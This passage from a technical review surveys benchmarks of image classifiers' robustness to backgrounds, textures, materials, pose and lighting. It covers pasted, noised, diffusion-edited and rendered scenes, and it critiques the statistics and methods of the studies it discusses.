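which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten classifiers, after adjusting for differences in scale. If the original photograph showed a hen, another bird is a close replacement and a holster a more distant one.

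Accuracy fell as distance increased in all 35 models they tested, by 9–19 points from the closest replacements to the most distant. They compared pasted images only with other pasted images, for the same reason Xiao and colleagues needed mixed-same. The decline remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, it remained after they also adjusted for how sharply the object's edge stood out.

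However, the result depends on the definition of distance. The distances came from classifiers, so "distant" partly means "easy for a classifier to tell apart", and using them to test classifiers could be circular. Bersch and colleagues repeated the analysis with distances based on networks first trained without labels and found the decline again. But distances based on the wording of class names or on WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, gave curves of a different shape. The steady decline therefore applies to classes that image models represent differently, and it may not hold for classes that are only unrelated in meaning.

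The effect of distance is also an average over different kinds of scene. On natural backgrounds, accuracy mostly fell with distance, as expected, but it rose on a smaller group of backgrounds, which were more often streets, rooms and other human settings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations about what they contain.

Bersch and colleagues also examined the errors of one transformer, ViT-B/16. In some errors, many individual image patches pointed to the right object, but the final answer was wrong. A rule that used the patch evidence to reorder the model's top answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though only on the images they had used to develop it. Most of the decline with distance came from errors in which few patches pointed to the right object.

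### Adding noise to one part of the picture

Another way to compare object and background is to leave both in place and damage one of them. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, added random noise only inside the object's outline or only outside it. They then calculated

relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) ÷ (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)),

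where a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average. A positive result means that noise on the object does more harm.

Suppose one model scores 85% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, and another scores 95% and 80%. The first model has the larger difference, 25 points against 15, but the second has the higher relative sensitivity, 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60 against 0.25 ÷ 0.55 = 0.45. This is because the second model's higher average accuracy limits its difference to at most 25 points, compared with 55 for the first.

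Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small pixel changes calculated to fool it, lowered this score in ResNets. The adversarially trained ResNets were thus relatively more sensitive to the background than ordinary ones.

Noise weakens the background's cues without adding cues for another class. A model could therefore do well on this test and still answer "insect" when a dog is pasted onto the leaf from a beetle photograph. The edge of the noise also traces the object's outline, which may help a model that recognizes shapes.

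### Editing photographs with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. To edit a photograph, a program adds noise to it and then has the model remove the noise in steps, guided by a caption describing the desired result. This method can blend an object into its surroundings better than pasting can, and can change what the object appears to be made of.

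Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used diffusion models to make *ImageNet-E*, whose images cover 373 ImageNet classes and vary an object's background, size, position or direction. They report that small changes to the background lowered top-1 accuracy by about 9% on average.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, applied a similar approach to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel instead of the whole image. Their program has a language model rewrite the photograph's caption, for example from "a white horse" to "a wooden horse", and a diffusion model then makes the change. When only the object should change, the program restores the rest of the picture at every step:

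z* ← M · z* + (1 − M) · z

Here z* is the diffusion model's internal representation of the edited image, z is that of the original, and M is 1 inside the object's outline and 0 outside it. The outline stays where it was, so the original pixel labels still apply. To change size or position, the program shrinks or moves the object, makes the same change to the labels and fills the gap.

Yin and colleagues edited photographs from Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff to make Pascal-EA and COCO-EA. They scored 13 models by mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, calculated for each class and then averaged. The table gives the average score out of 100, with the change from the unedited images in brackets. The unedited images also passed through the diffusion model, so any damage it does to images in general affects both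 sides of the comparison.

| | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| New colour | 80.5 (−2.7) | 41.9 (−2.0) |
| New material | 60.0 (−23.2) | 39.2 (−4.7) |
| New weather | 79.6 (−3.6) | 37.5 (−6.4) |
| New style, such as a painting | 76.2 (−7.0) | 35.6 (−8.3) |

Yin and colleagues conclude that material matters more than the other three properties. Their Pascal-EA results support this, but on COCO-EA both style and weather lowered the average more than material did. The large drop on Pascal-EA may also be due as much to the labels as to the models, since a horse made of wood is arguably a statue.

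Open-vocabulary models, which accept class names written in ordinary words and usually train on far more data, lost the smallest share of their score under these edits. On Pascal-EA they kept 90–94% of their unedited score, compared with 81–86% for convolutional networks. Changes in size and position caused smaller losses, with no clear difference between model types. Under those changes, all 13 models kept 94–99% of their score on Pascal-EA and 89–94% on COCO-EA.

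Among four training methods that alter images, only CutMix, which replaces a rectangle of one training image with a piece of another, helped with changes in size and position. It raised one model's score by 3.1 points on mild size changes and 4.1 points on mild position changes. Yin and colleagues attribute this to training on partial and displaced objects, but training on composite images may instead make a model less sensitive to traces of editing. All four methods lowered the same model's score on new materials, from 61.5 to between 48.5 and 56.8.

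### Generating images and keeping only the hard ones

For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated new pictures instead of editing existing ones. They prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with captions such as "a backpack in the wheat field". The captions combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A large version of CLIP recognized 94–96% of the images, so unusual combinations alone did not make the test hard.

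Zhang and colleagues made their test set hard by keeping only the images that all four of their surrogate models (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50) misclassified. People then removed invalid images. Of the 4,835 that remained, 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

Models not used in the selection also did badly. ResNet-101 scored 67.7% on ImageNet and 12.6% on ImageNet-D. But Zhang and colleagues also applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and this experiment shows that little of such a drop can be attributed to backgrounds, textures or materials.

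| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs the surrogates got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVa | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

All three models did worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D, although nobody had changed anything in the photographs. Selection alone can therefore produce drops of this size. (LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 answer questions about images and had to choose between the right class and one wrong class, so guessing would score 50%.)

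Researchers also can't tell from the selected images which factor does more harm. Suppose the surrogates all fail on 50 of 1,000 images with indoor backgrounds and on 200 of 1,000 with underwater ones. Underwater backgrounds are four times as likely to cause a shared failure, but a new model could still recognize 20% of the images kept from each group. To estimate a factor's effect, researchers would need the results on the whole pool, including the images the models got right.

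ImageNet-D is more useful as a collection of errors that models share, but the generated images it left out, which the surrogate models had classified correctly, are useful for training. When Zhang and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 extra training on these images, its accuracy on ObjectNet's real photographs rose from 21.5% to 26.1%, so some of what it learned from generated scenes carried over to real ones. Training on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy to 24.8%.

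### Changing one property in small steps

A light dusting of snow and a blizzard are both "snow", but a test that compares snow with no snow gives only one result. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made the amount adjustable. For each object class and each type of change, they trained a small set of corrections to the weights of Stable Diffusion, known as a LoRA adapter. The adjusted generator has the weights

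θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

where θ stands for the original weights, θ_LoRA for the corrections and s for their strength. At s = 0 the generator makes an ordinary picture, and higher values add more snow. Dünkel and colleagues start each series from the same random noise and leave the adapter off for the first quarter of the steps, when the generator sets the layout. The object therefore stays roughly in place as the snow builds up.

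The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 types of change, each at five strengths. Eight of the changes are styles, such as cartoon or pencil sketch, and six are kinds of weather. A model's failure point for a series of images is the lowest strength at which its answer is wrong. If a model recognizes a bus at strengths 0, 1 and 1.5 but not at 2, its failure point for that series is 2.

Some model rankings changed with the strength of the edit. When Dünkel and colleagues made images look more like paintings, a standard transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than the other models at low strengths but more at high strengths, so a test at a single strength would have missed the change.

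Failures built up gradually in snow but were concentrated around s = 1.5 for cartoons. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that models may start to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, the list of classes accounts for part of the sudden failure, since "comic book" is a reasonable label for a cartoon of a bus.

To summarize the results, they used the relative corruption error from ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

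| Model | Type | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | state-space model | 0.57 |
| DeiT-3 | transformer, modern training | 0.61 |
| ConvNeXt | modern convolutional network | 0.69 |
| ResNet-152 | older convolutional network | 0.79 |
| ViT | transformer, standard training | 0.93 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models, which process image patches as a sequence, are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. One such model with a lead of 0.04 is weak evidence for that conclusion. The two transformers differ by 0.32, mainly because their developers trained them differently, so training may matter more here than the type of network.

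### Checking that nothing else changed

All these tests assume that the edit changes only the intended property. Generators often break this assumption because they learn from captioned photographs in which properties occur together. Yin and colleagues give the example of an object whose material changes to wood and whose colour changes to brown at the same time. A drop in the tested model's score could then be due to either change. The generator may also blur edges, distort details, or produce something that is no longer the labelled object.

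Running a photograph through the editor without asking for a change tests whether the editing process itself lowers scores. In the "unedited" row of Yin and colleagues' table, the average score fell by only 1.2 points on Pascal-EA and 0.7 on COCO-EA, so the diffusion process itself does little damage. But this check can't detect faults that appear only when the content changes, such as a badly drawn join between a metal leg and a wooden one. It also doesn't cover the paper's size and position tests, which use the original photograph as the baseline, so the measured loss includes the effect of any fault in the filled gap.

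They tested those edits separately by having a network score how unusual the pictures look. The scores for their edited pictures overlapped with the scores for the originals by 92–93%, compared with 83–84% for pictures made with ImageNet-E's editor. They attribute the difference to how the editors work: ImageNet-E's erases the whole object and pastes it back, while theirs fills only the area the object no longer covers.

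A second check filters out bad images automatically. Many researchers use CLIP to test whether an image still matches its class name, but hard images can fail this test even if they do match. Dünkel and colleagues had people label a set of generated images and compared two filters on it.

| Filter | Faulty images removed | Good images wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's match with the class name | 90% | 36% |
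| Combined filter | 88% | 12% |

The combined filter also uses both CLIP and DINOv2 to compare each edited image with the original. On images that passed the CLIP filter, ResNet-50 appeared more robust than on the images people had approved, because the filter had removed many of the hard ones. With the combined filter, ResNet-50's accuracy fell about as much as it did on the approved images.

Yin and colleagues' filter has a similar risk. It removes poor pictures and also ignores any pixel where a segmentation model's loss, a measure of its error, is more than twice or less than half the usual value for that class. This removes nonsense regions, but it can also remove regions where the edit caused the model to make errors.

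People can catch faults that filters miss. In a user study of CNS-Bench, participants found that about 1% of the filtered images did not show the labelled class, which is too few to explain large drops in accuracy. For ImageNet-D, 679 workers judged whether they could recognize the labelled object in an image, or could use the pictured object as the labelled one, and they agreed 91% of the time.

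Human checks are especially important when researchers keep only the images that models get wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generated images show the wrong object, and the surrogate models fail on all 10 and on 50 of the other 990. Keeping only the failures raises the share of faulty images from 1% to 17% (10 of 60).

To compare generated images with real photographs, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the OOD-CV training set and tested it on OOD-CV's weather photographs and on generated images of the same kinds of weather. Accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and then fell, but remained above the accuracy on the real photographs. They attribute the difference to other problems in the real photographs, such as noise and low image quality. This explanation fits the differences between OOD-CV's groups of photographs, but generated fog may also be easier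 to see through than real fog.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, tried to avoid image editing. They took the list of numbers that CLIP computes for a photograph, moved it in a direction set by two captions, and calculated exactly where CLIP's answer switches. In one example, the answer for a picture of gyoza switches to "samosa" 77% of the way towards "triangular gyoza". They still needed series of images to check that this direction matched a visible change. They found that generated series can contain artefacts and that real photographs can differ in properties other than the one being tested, and they call for benchmarks that control that property more closely.

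Lighting may be especially hard to control with a generator. When Yin and colleagues turned daytime street scenes into night ones, the images scored worse on a standard measure of realism than those from an older style-transfer method. Their snow, rain and fog images, however, scored better than earlier synthetic versions. They suspect that diffusion models have trouble adjusting brightness and light, and they leave changes in illumination to future work.

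## Tests with rendered 3D objects

A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a 3D scene. To move a lamp, a researcher changes its coordinates and runs the program again, and the shading and shadows change to match. Rendering avoids the main faults of edited photographs because nobody has to erase part of a picture or fill a gap. However, rendered pictures may not look enough like photographs.

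### How a renderer makes an image

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, divide the description of a scene into five parts:

- the object's shape, stored as a mesh of small triangles
- the texture of its surface
- the background
- the camera
- the lights

In a rendered scene, researchers can show a chair from a new angle without changing the chair, the room or the lighting. They can also combine any viewpoint with any background, so these factors don't have to be correlated as they are in everyday photographs.

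Physically based renderers work out how light travels through the scene. Beilharz and Wallis (2025), in *MRD*, give the standard equation for the light that leaves a point x in a direction ω_o, such as towards the camera:

L_o(x, ω_o) = L_e(x, ω_o) + ∫ f_s(x, ω_i, ω_o) · L_i(x, ω_i) · cos θ_i dω_i

L_e is the light the point emits, which is zero for a mug. L_i is the light arriving from direction ω_i. f_s depends on the material and determines how much of that light the surface scatters towards the camera. θ_i is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. The integral adds up the light from all directions.

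If a lamp directly above a point on a table moves to 60 degrees from the vertical at the same distance, cos θ falls from 1 to 0.5, so the point receives half as much light from it. The renderer repeats this calculation for every visible point. Some of the light has already bounced off other surfaces, which makes an exact solution impossible for realistic scenes, so the renderer averages over many randomly chosen light paths. Faster renderers, like those in many games, use rougher approximations.

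Changing one factor in the scene description changes more than one thing in the image. For example, moving the camera back makes a mug look smaller and brings more of the room into view, as it would in a real photograph.

### Familiar objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues tested how a network trained on ImageNet classifies ordinary objects at unusual angles. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30. Of these, 20 were vehicles, such as a school bus, and 10 were street objects, such as a traffic light. They rendered each object against a plain background so that nothing behind it could affect the prediction. The main network they tested was Inception-v3, which has 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet.

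They first tested common views, keeping each object upright and turning it in steps of 30 degrees at three distances, for 36 pictures per object. The network recognized 83.23% of these pictures. They then rotated each object at random and placed it anywhere in the camera's view. For the median object, the network recognized 3.09% of the resulting pictures.

The network's accuracy on the random pictures reflects distance as well as rotation. The random depths covered a range of 28 units, while the camera for the common views stood 4, 6 or 8 units away. Most of the random pictures therefore show the object much smaller than the common views do, and the network's correct answers were concentrated where the object was close. Alcorn and colleagues also describe naming an object from an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task, because some poses reveal too little to identify it.

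A second experiment changed one property at a time. For each object, it started with 100 random poses that the network had recognized, then gave a single property 100 new random values while holding the others fixed. The table lists typical results.

| Property changed | Share of new images misclassified | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
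| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |

Distance, pitch and roll affected the network's predictions most. The smallest changes that caused errors are less alarming than they look, because they started from random poses that the network happened to classify correctly. Its typical confidence on such poses was 0.41, compared with an average of 0.78 on the common views, so it was probably close to misclassifying many of them already. It may tolerate a larger turn from a common view, such as a bus seen from the front.

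Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random test in bright, medium and dark light. For the typical object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between settings, and they correctly conclude that the network fails on unusual poses whatever the light. But the result is weak evidence about the effect of light itself, because accuracy of around 3% can hardly fall further.

The same problem affects the finding that errors carry over from one network to another. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. But it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so Inception-v3's failure on a pose barely changed the chance that AlexNet would fail too. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, is more informative. YOLOv3 misclassified 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3.

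Training on unusual poses helped mainly with the objects in the training set. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on random poses of their 30 rendered objects, its error rate on those objects fell to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, its error rate was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what the training objects look like from all sides, but not much about how buses or taxis in general look when overturned.

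### Swapping the background and the surface

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a general tool for such tests using Blender, a free 3D graphics program. The user chooses the objects, the factors and their ranges, and the tool renders the scenes and records the model's predictions. They demonstrated it on a ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, rendering 16 everyday objects at random positions, angles and sizes in 20 environments. They then rendered one of the objects, a coffee mug, in all 408 environments they had collected.

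Accuracy depended heavily on the environment. Average accuracy across the objects was one fifth as high on a grey pier as in a factory yard. The orange and the lemon were much more sensitive to the background than the tennis ball.

The network classified the mug best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst in rooms and cities. This was unexpected because mugs are usually indoors, so a network that relied on typical surroundings should have done best there. Leclerc and colleagues counted the edges in each background and found that the network misclassified the mug more often on backgrounds with more edges. A background can therefore cause errors by being cluttered as well as by suggesting the wrong class, which Xiao and colleagues measured with pasted objects.

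Two details weaken this result. The network recognized only 13.4% of the mug's renders on plain white, so the experiment tested the 408 environments with an object the network rarely recognized to begin with. The tool also lights each object using the background image, so a mug in a field gets daylight and a mug in a kitchen gets kitchen light. The experiment therefore changed background and lighting together, and measuring the effect of the background alone would require keeping the lighting fixed.

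Rendering also removes one fault of the cue-conflict test, in which style transfer repaints both the object and its background. Leclerc and colleagues wrapped eight objects in seven animal skins and changed nothing else. Among images that the network had classified correctly with the original textures, the new skins cut accuracy by 90–95%, and the network's answers matched the skin more often than the object. The pitcher was an exception, as the network usually called it a vase. The results support Geirhos and colleagues' finding that networks tend to follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and show that the finding isn't an artefact of repainting the background. They don't show how much the network relies on texture when texture and shape agree.

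Rendered scenes are easy to change, so researchers can quickly test a possible explanation for an odd result. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that accuracy on the mug fell when its inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the researchers filled the rendered mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network's prediction stayed the same for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while adding water or milk shifted its predictions towards classes such as "bucket" and "pill bottle". One person went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

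### Comparing several factors

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, compared five factors using the same objects. They took fifty 3D models from each of 54 classes and gave each factor a canonical, or usual, value, such as upright for pose. They varied pose, position, size and lighting colour over 101 evenly spaced values each, and used 25 backgrounds. The dataset contained about 7 million images, including some that varied two or all five factors together.

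They adapted 11 pretrained models to the 54 classes using canonical images, either by training only a new final layer (linear evaluation) or by updating the whole network (finetuning). They then tested the models on objects left out of training. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one factor departs from its canonical value.

| | Linear evaluation | Finetuning |
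|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on canonical images | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| Pose | −42.0 | −50.0 |
| Background | −26.2 | −22.1 |
| Size | −22.7 | −20.2 |
| Position | −5.8 | −6.4 |
| Lighting colour | −2.1 | −3.2 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models handle changes in position and lighting colour well because standard training already includes similar changes. Shifting an image sideways resembles moving the object, and changing the image's colours resembles changing the colour of the light. These edits can't show an unseen side of an object, such as the back of a chair, which is consistent with the small effect of the augmentation method AugMix on robustness to pose and shape changes in OOD-CV.

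The ranking also depends on how far each factor varied, because turning a chair by 90 degrees and changing the lamp from white to orange can't be measured on a common scale. A wider range of colours or a narrower range of poses would bring the figures closer together. The large drop for pose is still informative because people see objects from many angles, but the claim that pose matters 15 times as much as lighting colour would be true only for these ranges.

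Ibrahim and colleagues also conclude that finetuning makes models less robust, but their table doesn't support this well. The average drop in accuracy over the five factors grew only from 19.8 points with linear evaluation to 20.4 with finetuning, while accuracy on canonical images rose by over 10 points. The finetuned models were therefore more accurate on the varied images too. One model, MAE, accounts for the larger average drop. With linear evaluation, it reached only 21% on canonical images, so it had little accuracy to lose. Without MAE, finetuning reduces the average drop from 21.0 to 19.4 points.

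The models needed a lot of variety during training to close these gaps. For pose and size, quite a large gap remained even when half of the training images differed from the canonical value. When only some classes appeared in varied settings, the benefit extended to very similar classes but not to the rest. Alcorn and colleagues' retrained network generalized even less, barely improving on new objects from the same classes.

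Both studies were limited to simple scenes. Researchers at Meta and in Montreal used the Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, to make *PUG* (2023), a family of more realistic datasets. Its main test set, PUG: ImageNet, has 88,328 images of 724 objects in 151 ImageNet classes. Each object appears in 122 images that vary one factor at a time, covering 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations and 7 light intensities. The models need no extra training because the classes come from ImageNet.

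The table gives top-1 accuracy for five of the 11 models.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Yaw | Pitch | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.0% | 23.6% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.9% | 35.3% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| ViT-Base | 84.3% | 38.0% | 21.8% | 33.0% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 47.5% | 28.8% | 43.1% | 35.0% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
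| CLIP, large | 72.8% | 51.8% | 29.0% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

The published table doesn't give accuracy on renders with every factor at its default setting, so the first row doesn't show how much of ResNet-50's drop from 81.5% to 13.6% is due to the change of light. ResNet-50 scored no more than 38.1% for any factor, so the rendered objects were probably hard to recognize even under the default light. The columns can still be compared with each other, and light has the lowest accuracy for all 11 models. How surprising this is depends on the darkest and brightest settings, because people also fail to recognize objects in an almost black picture, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos found.

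The low accuracy under changed light is consistent with the small effect that Ibrahim and colleagues report, because they varied the light's colour, while PUG: ImageNet varies its intensity. Alcorn and colleagues also varied the intensity, but always pointed the main light straight down. None of the three studies measured the effect of moving the light, although this is easy to do in a renderer.

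More accurate models were not always more robust. ViT-Base is slightly more accurate than Swin on ImageNet photographs but less accurate for every factor in PUG: ImageNet. *PUG* reports no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under these changes. The correlation calculated from the 11 models in the table is 0.03 for size, 0.44 for background and 0.46 for light. With so few models, it would have to reach about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

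### Combinations that one-at-a-time tests miss

Changing one factor at a time can't reveal an interaction, because the images never combine two changes. In the earlier invented example of object size and background, such a test would omit small objects on unusual backgrounds, where accuracy was 50% instead of the 80% expected from adding the separate effects.

Leclerc and colleagues found that a network generally recognized an orange with high accuracy when they enlarged it to twice its usual size, but failed to recognize it at that size in one well-lit mountain scene. The average accuracy for each size or each background would have hidden this failure.

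Testing every combination of scene settings is impractical. The settings in PUG: ImageNet allow 64 × 7 × 9 × 18 × 18 × 7 combinations, or about 9.1 million images per object. At roughly one second per image, one graphics processor would need more than three months for one object. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 random combinations from a grid of 146,410 for each object.

PUG: Animals limits the number of settings so that it can test every combination. It has 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, which gives 215,040 images. Each animal is the same 3D model in every scene. If a classifier recognizes the elephant on a road but not in a museum, with the size, texture and camera unchanged, the change in background must have caused the error.

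This design also lets researchers choose which combinations a model sees during training. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds reached 80% accuracy on the other 14, but one trained on 30 did much worse on the other 34. Surprisingly, accuracy fell when a few animals appeared on every background during training while the others did not. This may be because some backgrounds then appeared only with those few animals, so the model could use those backgrounds as a shortcut.

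### Sampling scenes and searching for failures

Alcorn and colleagues' 3.09% is an average over randomly chosen scenes, so it depends on how they chose the scenes. They made every rotation equally likely, but buses on a road are almost always upright. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of placing 12 cars at random, which produces cars that face sideways or overlap. The paper introduces a programming language for describing more sensible distributions, such as cars that follow the direction of the road to within 5 degrees. Testing a model on scenes drawn from such a distribution estimates how it typically behaves under the stated conditions.

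The alternative is to search for scenes in which the model fails. Alcorn and colleagues did this too, looking for poses that would make the network give a particular wrong answer. One method nudged each property w of the pose up and down by a tiny amount and measured how the loss ℒ, which is low when the network is confident in the chosen wrong answer, changed:

∂ℒ/∂w ≈ [ℒ(w + h/2) − ℒ(w − h/2)] ÷ h, with h = 0.001

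They then moved the object in the direction that lowered the loss and repeated this 100 times. The search typically succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for trying poses at random.

A differentiable renderer can compute such slopes directly instead of rendering the scene twice for each property. This is difficult because small movements can cause sudden changes. *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (2025) gives the example of an object moving in front of a light and blocking part of it. Alcorn and colleagues got noisy slopes from the differentiable renderer available to them and succeeded in only 32% of attempts, though they caution that this figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

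*ViewFool* (2022) extends the search to real objects. It represents each one as a neural radiance field, a network that learns from photographs taken from several sides and can produce views from new angles. The method looks for a range of viewpoints that mislead the classifier, so that the error still occurs if the camera is slightly misplaced. Common classifiers were extremely vulnerable to these viewpoints, and many of the errors carried over to other models. The images form a test set called ImageNet-V.

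A follow-up, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), notes that photographic collections such as ObjectNet can't measure performance at the worst viewpoint. It also criticizes ViewFool for failing to find a diverse set of bad viewpoints. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues use a search that can cover several separate regions of viewpoints at once. They used it to make a larger test set, ImageNet-V+, and report that training on the viewpoints the search finds makes classifiers significantly more robust.

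A successful search shows that a model can fail, but not how often. If one model fails from 1 viewpoint in 10,000 and another fails from half of them, a good search finds a failure for both, so the two look equally bad. A random sample of 1,000 viewpoints would show the difference, but it would have about a 90% chance of missing the first model's failure. An unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that a model has no failures, since a better method might have found one.

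To learn more from a single failure, Fremont and colleagues write the failing scene as a program, then generate new scenes from it by varying some properties and holding others fixed. If a detector misses a car whatever its colour but finds it from a different angle, the angle explains the miss better than the colour does.

Beilharz and Wallis use differentiable rendering to search for scenes that differ physically but produce nearly the same activations (the numbers inside the network). In their experiments on materials, the target scene might show an object made of brushed metal. The program starts with the same object in a different material and repeatedly adjusts that material to make the network's activations for the two scenes more similar. The shape, camera and lighting stay fixed. If the activations end up matching while the materials still differ, the network is insensitive to that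 difference.

They tested six networks on four materials, and the match met their standard in 20 of the 24 cases listed in their table. The standard for each case is the similarity they reached when they matched the target's pixels instead, so it varies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, VGG passed on a translucent material with a similarity of 0.635, while ResNet-50 narrowly failed on another material with 0.993. VGG's result is poor evidence that the network treats the two scenes as the same. Stronger cases would show that particular changes of material don't affect a network, but not how often those changes occur in the images it is given.

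### Are rendered images realistic enough?

A network may fail on a rendered hammer simply because it looks unlike a photographed one. The network that Alcorn and colleagues tested was 83% accurate on common views of rendered objects, compared with 77% on ImageNet. This is only limited evidence against this explanation, because they used the same views to help choose the best 30 of their 100 3D models, which partly guaranteed a high score. They also made 116 pairs, each with a real photograph and a render that closely matches its pose and setting, and report that most of the renders could pass for photographs when viewed alone.

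For a more direct test, Leclerc and colleagues obtained 3D models of a real studio room and several real objects. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They recreated each scene in the room with the real object, using a phone app to match the position, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and drill, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

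This is good evidence that many failures on renders are real, at least for one network in one room. But the same study shows that a single 3D model can be unreliable, because accuracy on its renders can be far above or below accuracy on photographs, even in easy conditions. On a plain white background, the network recognized the rendered bowl 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for bowls in ImageNet photographs. For the lemon, the figures were 100% and 76%.

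Differences in accuracy between renders are more trustworthy than the accuracy scores for individual renders. If a bowl's surface looks slightly wrong in every picture, that fault can't by itself explain a drop in accuracy when the camera moves. The comparison fails when the fault gets worse as the factor being tested increases. For example, poorly modelled metal might look acceptable in soft light but wrong under a bright lamp, and the rendering error would then look like an effect of lighting.

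The objection is different for models that train on renders, because they can learn the renderer's peculiarities. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, tested this with 5,500 images from 500 groups of scenes. Each group has one correct image and ten that break a physical rule, for example by leaving out a shadow or a reflection. The model must identify which rule, if any, an image breaks. This task differs from naming objects but uses the same kind of controlled rendering.

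They took several steps to stop models from succeeding through artefacts:

- Training and test images came from different groups of scenes.
- Each faulty image had a correct counterpart that matched it in everything else, as far as possible.
- One test set produced the same faults by a method absent from training. A misplaced shadow, for instance, can come from moving the light or from copying in a shadow rendered separately.
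- The size of the affected area and the strength of the change were similar for both methods.

After training on such images, the question-answering model LLaVA scored 64.0 out of 100 on new scenes of the same kind. This score, macro-F1, gives each type of fault equal weight. The score fell to 52.4 on scenes with unfamiliar objects, materials and lighting, and to 40.8 when a new method produced the faults. Esfahani and colleagues conclude that the model had learned some useful categories but also relied strongly on traces of how the images were made.

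That is the most likely explanation, though the new method may also have produced harder images. Human scores would help check this, but they exist only for the familiar kind, on which people scored 82.0, and not for the other two sets. Esfahani and colleagues also acknowledge that some images still have halos and small colour changes, and that their controls can't rule out every shortcut.

Their result matters most for Ibrahim and colleagues' study and the training experiments in PUG: Animals, which trained and tested models on images from the same renderer. Some of those models' accuracy may come from cues that real photographs lack. The networks in 3DB, PUG: ImageNet and Alcorn and colleagues' main tests were not trained on images from the test renderer, so the greater risk is that unfamiliar-looking renders made them appear worse than they are. Recreating a sample of the scenes with real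 objects and photographing them would test for both problems, but it requires a physical copy of each object and a suitable setting.

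## Measuring how much each scene factor matters: sampling, regression and analysis of variance

Researchers can render thousands of pictures of one chair, but they still have to calculate how much each factor affects a model's predictions. Changing one factor at a time shows its effect only in an otherwise ordinary scene. Researchers can instead vary every factor in every picture and use statistics to separate the effects. Because the rendering program sets the factors independently, this works without the causal graphs that Drenkow and colleagues use for photographs.

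Galella and colleagues built MAPS (Manifolds of Artificial Parametric Scenes) for this kind of analysis. They also used an earlier dataset of the same name to study how networks represent gradual changes in hue, camera angle, lighting and size.

### The objects in MAPS

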